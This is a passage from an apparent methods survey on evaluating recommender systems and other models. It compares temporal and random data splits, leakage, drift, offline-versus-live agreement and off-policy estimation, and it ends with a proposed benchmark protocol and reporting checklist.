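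Peng and colleagues present the APS result as their clearest case of inflated scores and note that the amount of inflation varies by dataset. On the other three datasets, 14 of the 21 errors were lower under the temporal split, so the random split usually made the task look harder. The gap was large only where the windows span years, which fits the earlier finding that mixing past and future matters less in short logs.

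Part of the APS gap may not come from leakage, because the two protocols use different tasks. Under the random split, a model gets each paper's early citations and predicts the ones that follow. The temporal split uses calendar windows, so the model gets five years of citations to any paper cited in that period, including papers that are decades old, and predicts the following five years. Nobody knows how the models would have scored on the second task with shuffled dates, which a control like Roth's would measure.

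The ranking changed most on APS too. CasFlow, which learns from the graph of who shared what, came first under the random split and fifth under the temporal one, where CasTemp came first. As with VBCAR on grocery purchases, the winning model came from the team that ran the test: Peng and colleagues designed CasTemp and recommend the temporal protocol. They ran the six other models with each model's original published settings.

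### Where the newest training data should go

The way data are split can also matter for industrial tables. *TabReD* contains eight tables, four from competitions and four from a large technology company, that cover tasks such as predicting loan defaults, cooking times and courier arrivals. Rubachev and colleagues trained on the oldest rows, tuned on the next and tested on the newest. The methods ranked differently than they did under random splits. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had a smaller lead, and several complicated neural networks lost their advantage over simple ones.

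Retrieval methods did badly. For each new row, they look up similar training rows and combine their labels, much like the grid method that searches an archive of earlier states. The result seemed to show that retrieval copes poorly with change over time.

In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept the post-cutoff test sets fixed and changed only how they split the earlier rows between training and validation. To their surprise, choosing the validation rows at random gave better test scores than choosing them by date. Retrieval methods gained the most, and the ranking of methods moved back towards the one usually seen on shuffled data.

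Cai and Ye traced the gain from random validation to two causes. First, when the validation rows are the newest ones before the cutoff, the model never trains on the data most like the test period. They isolated the effect of this delay by holding the validation and test sets fixed and moving the training rows closer to the cutoff, which improved the scores around that date. Second, the validation rows resemble the training rows more than the test rows do, so tuning favours settings that fit the past too closely. Random validation also made results vary more from run to run. They therefore designed a split by date that keeps the newest rows for training, and it did about as well as random validation with more stable results.

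Andronov and Kolesnikov, by contrast, usually got better test scores from tuning by date, probably because they retrained on the validation rows before testing and *TabReD* did not. A retrieval method can only look up rows in its archive, so leaving out the newest ones is especially harmful. Retrieval's poor results on these tables are therefore due as much to the missing rows as to the method.

All of this concerns the rows before the cutoff. Cai and Ye still test on later data, so their result does not support using a random test set.

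### Harder data or an outdated model

A score that falls after the cutoff may mean that the model is out of date, or that the later records are harder for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that researchers usually assume the first and overlook the second. Their remedy is to compare the old model with one trained on the period it is tested on:

adaptation score = average accuracy of the old model on later periods / average accuracy of models trained on those periods

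The clearest example is predicting whether a pupil is male or female from American high-school yearbook portraits. Around 1970, one model's accuracy was about 99% on portraits from its own period and 77% on later ones. Its adaptation score, which divides its accuracy on the later portraits by that of models trained on them, was about 90%, so those models must have reached only about 77/0.9 = 86%. By this estimate, 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder portraits and nine from an outdated model.

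The calculation resembles the breakdown into two terms of the gap between a random split's score and a launched system's score, and a company can use it to judge whether retraining would help. The 77% is still correct, because a company that launched the old model would have got that score whatever the cause of the drop. The calculation needs labelled data from the later period, so it can explain a drop only after the fact. If a single period has few records, the reference model will be weak, which makes the old model look better than it is.

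#### Which models lose the most

A random split can pick the wrong model as well as exaggerate the scores, because some models lose more accuracy than others on data from other periods. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many kinds of neural network on yearbook portraits, Amazon reviews and abstracts of scientific papers, and tested each on earlier and later periods. They found that the networks with the highest accuracy within the training period tended to degrade fastest, because the detailed features that helped them most were often the ones that changed. Networks that used a frozen, pretrained encoder started with lower accuracy and declined more slowly.

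Iovine and colleagues compared six methods for classifying satellite images by land use. The one based on contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell similar images from dissimilar ones, was the most accurate on images from its training period, at 32.8%. On images from later years it came fifth, at 21.3%, while simple fine-tuning came first, at 27.1%. On the yearbook portraits, however, the same contrastive method was the best of seven on later years.

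The slower decline of pretrained encoders may be partly due to temporal leakage through pretraining. Several of the encoders that Holzinger and Colletti used were released years after the last yearbook, and Mu and colleagues raise the same concern about BERT, which was released after their rumour benchmarks.

### Predicting a language model's next score

Language models have the same problem, but their benchmarks often pool questions from many years into one score. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, treat that score as a prediction of how well the model will do in the future and examine how accurate it is.

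They first tested how well training carries over between years. For each of three large collections of web text, they trained a separate small language model, with 411 million parameters, on each year's documents. They then measured every model's loss (its error in predicting the next word, roughly) on every other year. Let L(s, t) be the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s. The quantity of interest is

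excess loss = L(s, t) - L(t, t)

Subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test year removes the difficulty of that year's text. Iovine and colleagues divide by the score of a model from the later period for the same reason. The excess loss grew with the number of years between training and test, and it was larger when the training year came before the test year than when it came after.

This is another reason to distrust random splits. For most test records, a random split puts both earlier and later records in the training set, so it partly tests backward prediction, which is easier than the forward prediction a launched model has to make.

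The second experiment tested 19 openly available models from four families (Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3) on 12 datasets with dates, covering tasks such as answering biomedical questions and classifying patents. Thomas and colleagues predicted each model's score in a given year from its scores on earlier years' questions. The usual practice of pooling amounts to predicting the average of all earlier years' scores. The alternative was to repeat the most recent earlier year's score.

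Suppose a model answers 70%, 66%, 62% and 58% of the questions from four successive years correctly, and then 54% of those from the fifth. The pooled average predicts 64% for the fifth year, which is ten points too high, while the latest score predicts 58%, which is four points too high. Real scores move less steadily. Over the 19 models and 12 datasets, using the latest score instead of the pooled average reduced the average error by about a third, and on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, by 45%. The older an evaluation was, the worse it predicted later scores.

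The models didn't change in this experiment, so the shifts in scores came from the questions. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored lower over time on a test of scientific citations but higher on questions about the news, so a researcher can't correct a pooled score by subtracting a fixed amount for age.

Thomas and colleagues found that selecting a model by its latest yearly score, or by a time-series forecast of its score, picked the best future performer more often than selecting by the pooled score. The advantage grew with the number of candidate models.

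Using only the newest data has limits, however. With monthly scores, using the latest month's score as the forecast reduced the error by only about a fifth, and every forecasting method that also used earlier months did better. A month contains fewer questions than a year, so its score is noisier.

Liu's click data show a similar limit. Correcting the predictions with the latest six hours of clicks made calibration worse in 14 to 17 of 48 cases. Using 12 hours instead cut the number of harmful corrections from 13–17 to 3–5 out of 36, but using 24 hours raised it again. A sample of only 5% of the advertisements from the 12-hour window gave 88% of its benefit, so the hours covered mattered more than the number of clicks. For most test days, the six-hour window contained only the previous evening, when traffic does not represent the whole day well.

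## What live systems show, and what logged data cannot

Most of the evidence so far compares one offline score with another. Gusak and colleagues, for example, rated the common splits against a temporal split with successive targets, which is only a proxy for live use. A company with its own platform can check an offline score directly by running the system with real users.

### The A/B test

In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the old or the new system and compares a measure such as the click-through rate, which is clicks on recommendations divided by the number of times the site showed them. Both systems run at the same time, so a holiday or a big news story affects both groups alike. A difference too large to be due to chance therefore comes from the systems themselves, which is why the A/B test is the usual check on an offline score.

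Detecting a small improvement in a live test takes a lot of traffic. Suppose the current version has a click-through rate of 5% and the candidate would raise it to 5.1%. The test needs about 750,000 independent impressions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Purchases are rarer than clicks, so tests on sales need even more. Hidasi and Czapp point out that outsiders cannot repeat such a test, because production systems are private.

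### Offline scores beside live results

Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) report in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* that recommending the most popular stories on the Swiss news site was the best strategy offline and the worst one live. Garcin's doctoral thesis, *Aggregating Information from the Crowd* (2014), gives the details. The offline test used 227,831 clicks from three weeks in which the site had no recommender. Garcin fed the clicks to each system in their original order. After every click the system suggested three stories, and it scored a success if the reader's next click was on one of them. This is a form of prequential evaluation, so no later data leaked into the test.

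For the live test, the site assigned each visit at random to one of three systems. One recommended the most popular stories, one recommended random stories, and one used a context tree, which learns from the order in which people read stories. The systems learned for a week before two weeks of measurement. Offline, the most-popular list had come first and random stories last, with a success rate near 1%. Live, the most-popular list had a click-through rate below 7% at every visit length. Random stories reached 7.7% on visits of two articles, 8.9% on medium visits and 9.7% on long ones. The context tree reached 10.8% on medium visits and 13.1% on long ones, and beat random stories by 11% overall.

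Garcin explains that readers had already seen the popular stories on the front page. The offline test rewarded a system for predicting the story a reader was about to open anyway. Hidasi and Czapp describe the same flaw more generally, pointing out that a recommender that predicted behaviour perfectly would suggest only what users would have found for themselves. A better split would not have fixed this, because Garcin's offline test already respected the order of events.

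The study also includes a comparison without random assignment, which is much harder to interpret. Visits with at least one click on a recommendation averaged between 3.4 and 4.0 articles, depending on the system, compared with 1.25 for other visits. But readers chose whether to click, and a visit with such a click includes at least two articles by definition. Garcin concedes that people who click on recommendations may simply be those who make longer visits.

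Two other studies found similar contradictions. Stella, Rossetti and Zanker (2016), in *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms*, tested algorithms offline and online with the same participants and found that the two rankings clearly disagreed. Gipp, Genzmehr and Nürnberger, in *A comparative analysis of offline and online evaluations*, found that offline and online results for research-paper recommenders often contradicted each other. Neither abstract names the offline split, so these findings are evidence against offline tests in general and do not show whether a split by date would have helped. In contrast, Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, found that properly conducted offline experiments correlated well with A/B tests.

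#### Three studies with industrial data

Three studies report figures for the agreement between offline metrics and online performance. Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, worked with five live services, including a pet store and a video site. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, studied product search at Amazon. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran their test on the online shop OTTO.

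| Study | Offline test | Live test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasalický and colleagues | Leave-one-out (each interaction in turn, predicted from all the user's others), and a version that uses only the user's earlier ones | Five models per site over 18 days | Picked the best live model in 12.86% of cases with leave-one-out, and in 34.29% with time order plus a penalty for popular items |
| Wang and colleagues | About two million real queries, replayed shortly after shoppers typed them | 114 pairs of ranking models, compared by units purchased | Same winner in up to 94% of all pairs, and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a significant live difference |
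| Wilm and Normann | Temporal split | Five variants of one model, 26.5 million impressions over two weeks | 1% more Recall@20 went with 0.9% more click-through |

Kasalický and colleagues come closest to comparing splits by live results, but their evidence is thin. They tested 14 list lengths at each of five sites, or 70 cases. Ordinary leave-one-out chose the right model in 9 of them, and the version with a popularity penalty did so in 24. Picking one of the five models at random would be right about 14 times, so ordinary leave-one-out did worse than chance. All 14 list lengths at a site share the same live results, so the sample is closer to five cases than 70. The 24 is also optimistic, because it is the best result from 21 strengths of the penalty. Neither version uses the same cutoff time for all users. Kasalický and colleagues suggest a sliding-window test, which would, as future work.

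Wang and colleagues used interleaving instead of an A/B test. Interleaving merges the results of two ranking models into one list, shows it to a shopper, and compares what the shopper buys from each model. It is far more sensitive than an A/B test, so they could compare many models. The high agreement they found between offline and live results was for typed queries, which are much stronger evidence of what a shopper wants than a browsing history is. The offline queries were also very recent, so the test shows little about how well the agreement would hold over a longer horizon.

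At OTTO, the five variants came from a single model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. Recall@20 under a temporal split tracked click-through as that balance changed, but this does not show that the score could be used to choose between two different kinds of model. Each 1% gain in recall went with a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to an order, though Wilm and Normann still found that the trade-off increased the number of units sold.

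Company reports often list offline gains and A/B results together. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), for example, gives offline AUC gains for changes to an industrial recommender and A/B results on measures such as advertising spend. Readers can learn little from such lists about how often offline scores mislead, because companies generally run A/B tests only on models that did well offline. This leaves out models that would have done well live despite poor offline scores.

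No published study appears to have compared random, leave-one-out and temporal splits by how well each predicts live results. The claim that a temporal split is more realistic therefore rests on the argument about which data a system can have at launch, and on evidence from controlled leakage, changes in ranking between splits, and drift over time. One live result supports the claim. In the news experiment by Verachtert and colleagues, a shorter training window improved results under a split by date, and most of that gain carried over to real readers, but nobody scored the same change under a random split. The lack of such studies is partly explained by how few academics have a live platform. A company with live results for a hundred models could make the comparison by scoring those models again under each split.

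### What a log leaves out

A temporal split keeps later data out of training, but the test rows still come from a log of what people did with the items they came across. Suppose a shop's recommender shows each visitor one product, choosing A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After 1,000 visitors, the log looks like this:

| Product | Visitors who saw it | Clicks | Click-through rate |
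|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| B | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Suppose a shop's log contains 55 clicks, 45 on product A and 10 on product B. An offline test that scores a recommender by the share of these clicks it would have predicted gives 82% to one that always shows A and 18% to one that always shows B. On the live site, however, the one that always shows B would get twice as many clicks. The log contains more clicks on A because the shop showed A much more often. If the shop shows the products in the same proportions all year, moving the cutoff date between training and test data doesn't change the scores. This is called exposure bias. The log over-represents whatever the old recommender or the front page showed to many people, which is often what was already popular.

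If the shop launches a recommender that shows whichever product has the most clicks, every visitor sees A. Next month's log contains no clicks on B, and a temporal test on that month gives the new recommender a perfect score. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's choices shape the data later used to evaluate them. Rolling evaluation would repeat the error every month.

Page layout also affects behaviour. On some swissinfo.ch pages, moving the recommendations from the bottom to the top right more than doubled the click-through rate. The top-right box also held six stories instead of three, so position may not explain the whole gain. The gain was much larger than the 11% difference between the context tree and random stories, and no one could have predicted it from a log of the old layout.

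#### Checking offline rankings against fuller data

*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) measures how far offline rankings differ from rankings on much more complete data. It ranks 97 recommender configurations on MovieLens-32M and 123 on KuaiRec, a log from a short-video app, then retrains the same configurations and ranks them again by their scores on the fuller data.

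| Log | Offline test | Fuller data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-32M | Temporal split | 51 users' stated interest in films that several algorithms had recommended | -0.08 to 0.43 |
| KuaiRec | Five-fold cross-validation | Viewing records for 99.6% of the pairings of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos | -0.59 to -0.17 |

The ranges cover different list lengths, definitions of a relevant item, and sets of items to rank. Parajuli and colleagues consider a list of ten films that people are very interested in the most practical target. For that target, tau on MovieLens was between 0.17 and 0.29, so the temporal split ordered only about 59% to 65% of pairs correctly.

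On KuaiRec, the offline ranking was closer to the reverse of the correct one. A matrix factorisation configuration did best for ten-video lists on the nearly complete data but had an NDCG@20 of 0.0 on the log. It may have recommended videos that the app had rarely shown, so almost nobody in the log could have watched them. Some of the reversal could also come from the models, because several were designed for star ratings but were given viewing times.

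The two logs differ in much more than the split, so these results do not show that a temporal split is better than a random one. The MovieLens judgments also cover only films that some algorithm had recommended, which probably favours popular titles. The study does show that, even with a correct cutoff, an offline ranking can differ greatly from what people say they want.

Correcting for exposure doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues also tried labels that divide a product's purchases by the number of times shoppers saw it, adjusted for its position on the page. NDCG computed with these labels agreed with the live result on only 71% to 75% of the 114 pairs, compared with 93% to 94% for labels that used purchases alone. This may be partly because rates for rarely shown products are noisy.

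### Reweighting the old system's choices

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new recommender would have done from the log of an old one. It gives each logged click more weight if the new recommender would have been more likely than the old one to show that item, and less weight if it would have been less likely:

estimated click-through rate = (1/n) × sum over n visits of [click × (new probability of showing the item / old probability of showing it)]

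Here "click" is 1 if the visitor clicked and 0 if not. For a recommender that always shows B, each click on B in the shop's log has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each click on A has a weight of zero, so the estimate is 10 × 10/1,000 = 10%. For a recommender that always shows A, each click on A has a weight of 1/0.9, so the estimate is 45/0.9/1,000 = 5%. These are the true rates from the table, so the method ranks B above A, whereas the ordinary offline test ranked A above B.

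The method works only if the old recommender chose partly at random, with probabilities that the company recorded, and had some chance of showing every item that the new one would show. If it never showed a product C, no weight can recover C's click-through rate. The estimates are also noisy. The figure for B is based on 100 visits and has a standard error of about three percentage points, compared with about one point if all 1,000 visitors had been shown B.

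This noise grows quickly with the size of the catalogue. Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015), in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, tried a simple form of the method on swissinfo.ch. They used the log of the recommender that picked stories at random, keeping only the events where the context tree would have picked the same story. With 200 candidate stories, a match happens about once in 200 events, so only 266 of 55,587 events remained. Even so, the estimated click-through rate for a single recommendation followed the real one fairly closely over time.

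But the site showed three stories at once. With 200 candidates for three places, there are about 8 million possible lists, so the expected number of exact matches in the same log is 0.007. Maksai and colleagues tried matching only the third story, but the estimates then bore little relation to the real rates. Whether a reader clicks on the third story depends on the two above it, which the calculation ignored. Even to show one product at a time, a shop with a million products would need about a million random recommendations per match, and most of them would be useless to the customers who saw them.

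Maksai and colleagues predicted click-through rate from a combination of four offline measures: accuracy, diversity (how much the recommended stories differ), coverage (how much of the catalogue the system ever recommends) and serendipity (whether suggestions are both useful and unexpected). They fitted the formula on one stretch of live data and tested it on a later one. On swissinfo.ch, accuracy alone gave a typical error of 0.050 percentage points, worse than the 0.046 from assuming a constant click-through rate. Using all four measures cut the error to 0.020. However, the best weights differed between sites and algorithms, so a company would need its own live traffic to fit them.

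## Defaults for benchmark designers

A benchmark designer should describe the system's job before choosing a split, because most of the later choices depend on how often the system is retrained, how far ahead it predicts, and whether its users and items will be new. Mancino and colleagues conclude that no split is best in every context and that researchers should justify theirs by the task and the intended use.

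| Job | Test period | Target | New users and items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front page of a news site, retrained every hour | A few days, with hourly retraining during the test | Each next click | Nearly every article is new |
| Product pages of a shop, retrained every week | The week after the cutoff | Each next product view | Some of both, scored separately |
| Weekly email listing ten products | The week after the cutoff | Everything the customer buys that week, taken together | Known customers, some new products |
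| Archive estimating ratings its users never gave | None, since a random split fits | The missing ratings | Neither |

People usually use a public benchmark for different tasks. The defaults below are for the shop's task, predicting the next item, because that is the main task in sequential recommendation.

### Cutoffs and test periods

The main score should come from one temporal split, with a test period as long as the interval between retrainings. Ji and colleagues find it hard to choose the length of a test period, and the retraining interval is one way to set it. This rule is an inference from a remark by Gusak and colleagues that companies often run a sequential recommender for a day or a week before retraining it. They recommend a quantile that balances test users, test length and training data, but the same quantile gives a different test length on every log. On the shopping log YooChoose,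 the 0.9 quantile leaves 17 days for testing and the 0.975 quantile leaves five, so a designer who wants a week should set the split date directly.

If the log is long enough, three or four cutoffs guard against an unusual week. I would use the score from the latest cutoff as the main result, because recent evaluations best predicted later performance in the study by Thomas and colleagues, and report the other scores next to it instead of averaging them. Each extra cutoff requires more training. Tuning once, before the earliest cutoff, and reusing those settings reduces the computation. This leaks no future data, but the settings may be out of date by the last cutoff. A log of a few weeks has room for only one or two cutoffs.

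Designers can report scores by horizon without further training by freezing the model and scoring each later week separately. The weekly scores show how much a delay in retraining would lower performance. Readers who retrain every night can ignore the later weeks. A benchmark can also score known and new users separately after the cutoff, as Goel and colleagues do.

### Targets and averages

Scoring every interaction after the cutoff in turn is the best default for a shop because it matches how the system works between retrainings. Where that takes too much compute, Gusak and colleagues accept scoring only the last interaction or a random one, though the last one is less reliable on MovieLens.

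Two of the options they advise against still suit particular jobs. A weekly email gives the customer one list for the whole week, so scoring it against everything the customer buys that week is correct. A "welcome back" page should predict the first interaction after a long pause, so that interaction is the right one to test on.

They also average within each user before averaging across users. Suppose one shopper views a single product and the system predicts it, while another views nine and the system misses them all. The average over users is 50%, and the average over all ten views is 10%. A company that earns money per click may care more about the average over views. A benchmark can publish both, since they come from the same predictions.

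### Tuning and what the system may know

Models should be tuned on data from just before the cutoff, with the same kind of target as the test, then retrained on all the data before the cutoff. Gusak and colleagues recommend the same procedure, and based on their results, the last-interaction target, which takes less compute, is also acceptable for validation. They report that retraining doesn't substantially change the relative ranking of models, but Kendall's tau between the scores before and after retraining went as low as 0.6, so one pair of models in five could change places. I would skip retraining only when computing time is very short, and I would report having skipped it.

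Everything the system uses should be as it was at the time of prediction. The timeline scheme of Ji and colleagues applies this rule to training rows and to the pool of items, though for simplicity they assume that items never leave the catalogue. Shops do stop selling items, so a designer who has saved daily product lists should rank only what was on sale on the day of the prediction. Without daily lists, the usual approximation is to admit an item from its first recorded interaction, and the designer should report this.

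The same rule covers popularity counts and frequency filters. Mancino and colleagues point out that these filters are ambiguous. If a filter requires five interactions per user and per item, deleting the users with too few can push some items below five, and deleting those items can push more users below five. Repeating the filter until nothing changes fixes this, but hardly any of the surveyed papers report whether the filter was repeated.

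Some leaks matter more than others. Roth found that scaling features over the whole table made no measurable difference, so someone with limited time should check filters, item lists and popularity counts first. Doing all this properly leaves a sparser log with more cold items, but a live system has to handle both anyway.

### New items, baselines and error margins

A good default is to keep cold items among the targets and to publish separate scores for known and cold items, along with the percentage of targets that are cold. Volodkevich and colleagues argue that a test made up mostly of known items can favour methods that learn one vector per item over methods that read descriptions. Their Beauty results show why a single combined score isn't enough. Keeping cold targets, which made up 22.3% of all targets, lowered SASRec's NDCG@10 from 0.0348 to 0.0280. A model that never found a cold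 item would score about 0.0348 × 0.777 = 0.0270, so the drop is roughly what you would expect if SASRec found almost none of them. Leaving cold items out makes sense only when another system handles new products.

Every benchmark needs a most-popular baseline that counts only recent interactions, with the window length tuned like any other setting. In Verachtert and colleagues' work on news, a list counting only the last hour of interactions beat every trained model. A neighbour method and the graph heuristic of Han and colleagues are also easy to add. The trained systems should get the same choice of window, or the comparison will favour the baseline.

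Roth found that the usual 95% confidence interval from cross-validation, which divides the spread between folds by the square root of the number of folds, contained the true value only about 55% of the time. Leaving out the division raised this to about 87%. One reason is that the folds share most of their training data. Several cutoffs in one log do too, so I would not compute an interval from four cutoff scores as if they were independent. I infer from this result that it is better to resample the test users at each cutoff, always comparing two systems on the same users. That interval covers chance differences between users but not differences between weeks, which readers can see from the separate cutoff scores.

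### A random split for comparison

Reporting a random-split score next to the temporal one shows how much time matters on a particular log, provided both models train on the same number of rows. This size-matched control comes from Roth. For a recommender, the simplest version pools the training and test rows of the temporal split, draws a random test set of the same size, and trains on the rest with the same settings. It adds one training run per system.

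*Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction* (2026) applies the control to predicting deaths of young children in Bangladesh from four rounds of a health survey. The temporal split gave an AUC of 0.730. Pooling the survey rounds and splitting at random overstated this by 0.046. With equal training sizes, the overstatement was still 0.038, so training size explained only about a sixth of it.

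The choice of split mattered far more than the choice of model. Models differed by at most 0.015 within any one design, while the same model varied by roughly 0.09 to 0.11 between designs. A random split could also make the model look worse than a temporal split did. According to a random split of the 2022 survey alone, health workers would have to screen 11.0 children to find each death, compared with 5.6 according to the mixed split.

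If the gap is large after matching, readers should distrust random-split results on that log. A small gap is harder to interpret because it can mean either that little changed over time or that leakage raised the random score while older, harder test rows lowered it.

### Publishing and refreshing

Mancino and colleagues ask researchers to release code, configuration files and the actual splits. The most useful file labels every row of the log with one of the four split roles that Volodkevich and colleagues distinguish. If the licence forbids sharing the log, row numbers and labels are enough for anyone with their own copy. People can tune on a public test set, but a designer can reduce this by holding back the newest period until a set date.

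Benchmark scores also become outdated, and Thomas and colleagues suggest collecting new data when that happens instead of at fixed intervals. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled as the evaluation aged from one month to twelve. In another test, they chose between language models trained on all past years and models trained on only the last five. The latest yearly evaluation gave the right choice 97% of the time. Five-year-old evaluations gave the right choice only 51% of the time on general web text but stayed reliable on medical and scientific papers.

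It is hard to tell that a score is stale without collecting new data. A practical compromise is to add a small new test period every quarter and rebuild the whole benchmark when the order of the leading systems changes by more than the error margins allow. Old periods should stay available so that earlier results can still be interpreted. The newest month should not replace the earlier ones. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, relying on the latest month alone did not improve the choice of model, but a forecast from the whole series did.

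### Reasons for using another split

**A temporal cutoff leaves fewer test users.** On the eight logs of Gusak and colleagues, a cutoff at the 0.9 quantile kept only 10% to 44% of users in the test, while leave-one-out keeps them all. With a tenth of the users, the error margin is about three times as wide. This matters little on YooChoose, where 32,700 users remain and a hit rate of 10% has a margin of about 0.3 points, but it matters a lot on MovieLens-1M. There the designer can spread test cases over the whole timeline, as Ji and colleagues propose, or pick a better log. Leave-one-out would give a narrower margin, but the score would be for a different task.

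Comparability with earlier papers is a fair reason to run the old split as well, especially when the original files exist. It is a weak reason to run only the old split, because scores on the same split may still not be comparable. SASRec's NDCG@10 under leave-one-out on the Beauty log ranges from 0.033 to 0.059 across the studies by Han and colleagues, Volodkevich and colleagues, and Gusak and colleagues. Comparing a new system with any of these figures would mostly measure how well somebody tuned SASRec, so the designer has to rerun the old systems anyway.

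**Missing timestamps.** If a log has no recoverable dates, a temporal split is impossible, and assigning random dates doesn't help. Leave-one-out is the best remaining choice when the order of each user's interactions is known. Otherwise, only a random split is possible, and the paper shouldn't present the resulting score as a forecast. Designers who collect new data can avoid the problem by recording timestamps. If exact dates raise privacy concerns, they can shift every timestamp by the same secret amount, which preserves the order and the intervals.

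A temporal split can mislead when its only test period is unusual. In the click data studied by Liu, the random split's advantage reversed between test days, so a single day could have supported either conclusion. Using more cutoffs addresses this better than a random split, which averages over unusual and ordinary periods without showing the results for each.

**Tasks where time plays no part.** The archive in the first table is one example, and Mancino and colleagues accept random splits for filling in a fixed table of ratings. But people are not good at guessing which tasks qualify. *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing disease from a patient's breath with an electronic nose, found that AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.12 on average when the test data came from a later period, even though the task seems unrelated to time. It advises researchers to abandon random cross-validation in this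 field and calls temporal validation the minimum standard. Ageing sensors are a likely cause, since Roth lists them among the usual sources of drift. If the records have dates, running the size-matched comparison at two or three cutoffs is safer than assuming that time doesn't matter.

### A protocol for one year of shop data

Suppose a shop has a log of product views from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, with 10,000 views every day and 3,650,000 in all. (A real log would be less even.) The shop uses a recommender to suggest the next product to look at and retrains it weekly. Each cutoff falls at the end of the date shown, and each validation or test week holds 70,000 views.

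| Cutoff | Rows for tuning | Validation week | Rows for retraining | Test week | Later weeks, scored one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | 1,460,000 | 24–30 November | 1,530,000 | 1–7 December | 8–28 December |
| 31 January | 2,080,000 | 25–31 January | 2,150,000 | 1–7 February | 8–28 February |
| 31 March | 2,670,000 | 25–31 March | 2,740,000 | 1–7 April | 8–28 April |
| 31 May (main score) | 3,280,000 | 25–31 May | 3,350,000 | 1–7 June | 8–28 June |

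The December test covers Christmas shopping, so a system that wins only on that test is specialized for that season. The last two days of June go unused.

At each cutoff, the researcher removes rare products using only earlier rows, then tries 25 settings per system, including training windows of 30 days, 90 days and the whole log. Tuning at every cutoff takes 104 training runs per system, while tuning only before the first cutoff takes 25 + 4 = 29.

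Suppose the 70,000 views in the first week of June come from 14,000 shoppers, of whom 5,000 are new. Excluding the new shoppers' first views leaves 65,000 targets. If 1,000 of the new shoppers viewed only one product, 13,000 shoppers have at least one target. At a hit rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is at most about half a percentage point. If 5,200 targets are products that went on sale after 31 May, 8% of targets are cold, and the paper reports one score for those and another for the remaining 59,800.

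For the random comparison, the researcher pools all 3,420,000 rows from 1 July to 7 June, draws 70,000 at random for the test and trains on the other 3,350,000, as many as in the temporal split. Only about 1,430 of the random test rows would fall in the first week of June, too few to tell whether a gap in scores comes from the training data or from the test week. When data for July and August arrive, 31 July becomes the new main cutoff and the older scores stay online.

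### Reporting checklist

The last column lists who proposed each item. "Inferred" marks a rule that follows from published results but that none of the named researchers states in this form.

| Item | What to report | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Retraining interval, horizon, expected share of new users and items | Inferred from Mancino and colleagues, who ask for the intended use |
| Data | Source, version, what counts as an interaction, share of repeats and tied timestamps | Mancino and colleagues; Volodkevich and colleagues |
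| Filters | Thresholds, whether repeated until stable, dates of the rows used | Mancino and colleagues |
| Cutoffs | Exact dates and times, rule for ties, length of the test period | Length inferred from Gusak and colleagues |
| Row labels | Training, model input, target, excluded | Volodkevich and colleagues |
| Targets | Which later interactions count, treatment of new users, averaging rule | Gusak and colleagues |
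| Availability | Date of the item list and of every feature | Ji and colleagues; Mancino and colleagues |
| Tuning | Validation dates and targets, number of settings tried, whether retrained | Gusak and colleagues |
| Test set | Number of users and targets, share of new users and cold items | Volodkevich and colleagues |
| Leakage check | Share of targets with later rows in training, which should be zero | Volodkevich and colleagues |
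| Scores | Each cutoff, each week after it, known and cold items | Cold items: Volodkevich and colleagues; the rest inferred |
| Baselines | Recent popularity with a tuned window, a neighbour method | Window: Verachtert and colleagues |
| Error margins | 95% interval over users at each cutoff, number of random seeds | Inferred from Roth |
| Random comparison | Score with equal training and test size | Roth |
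| Files | Code, settings, row labels | Mancino and colleagues |
| Refresh | Date of the newest data, what would trigger a rebuild | Inferred from Thomas and colleagues |
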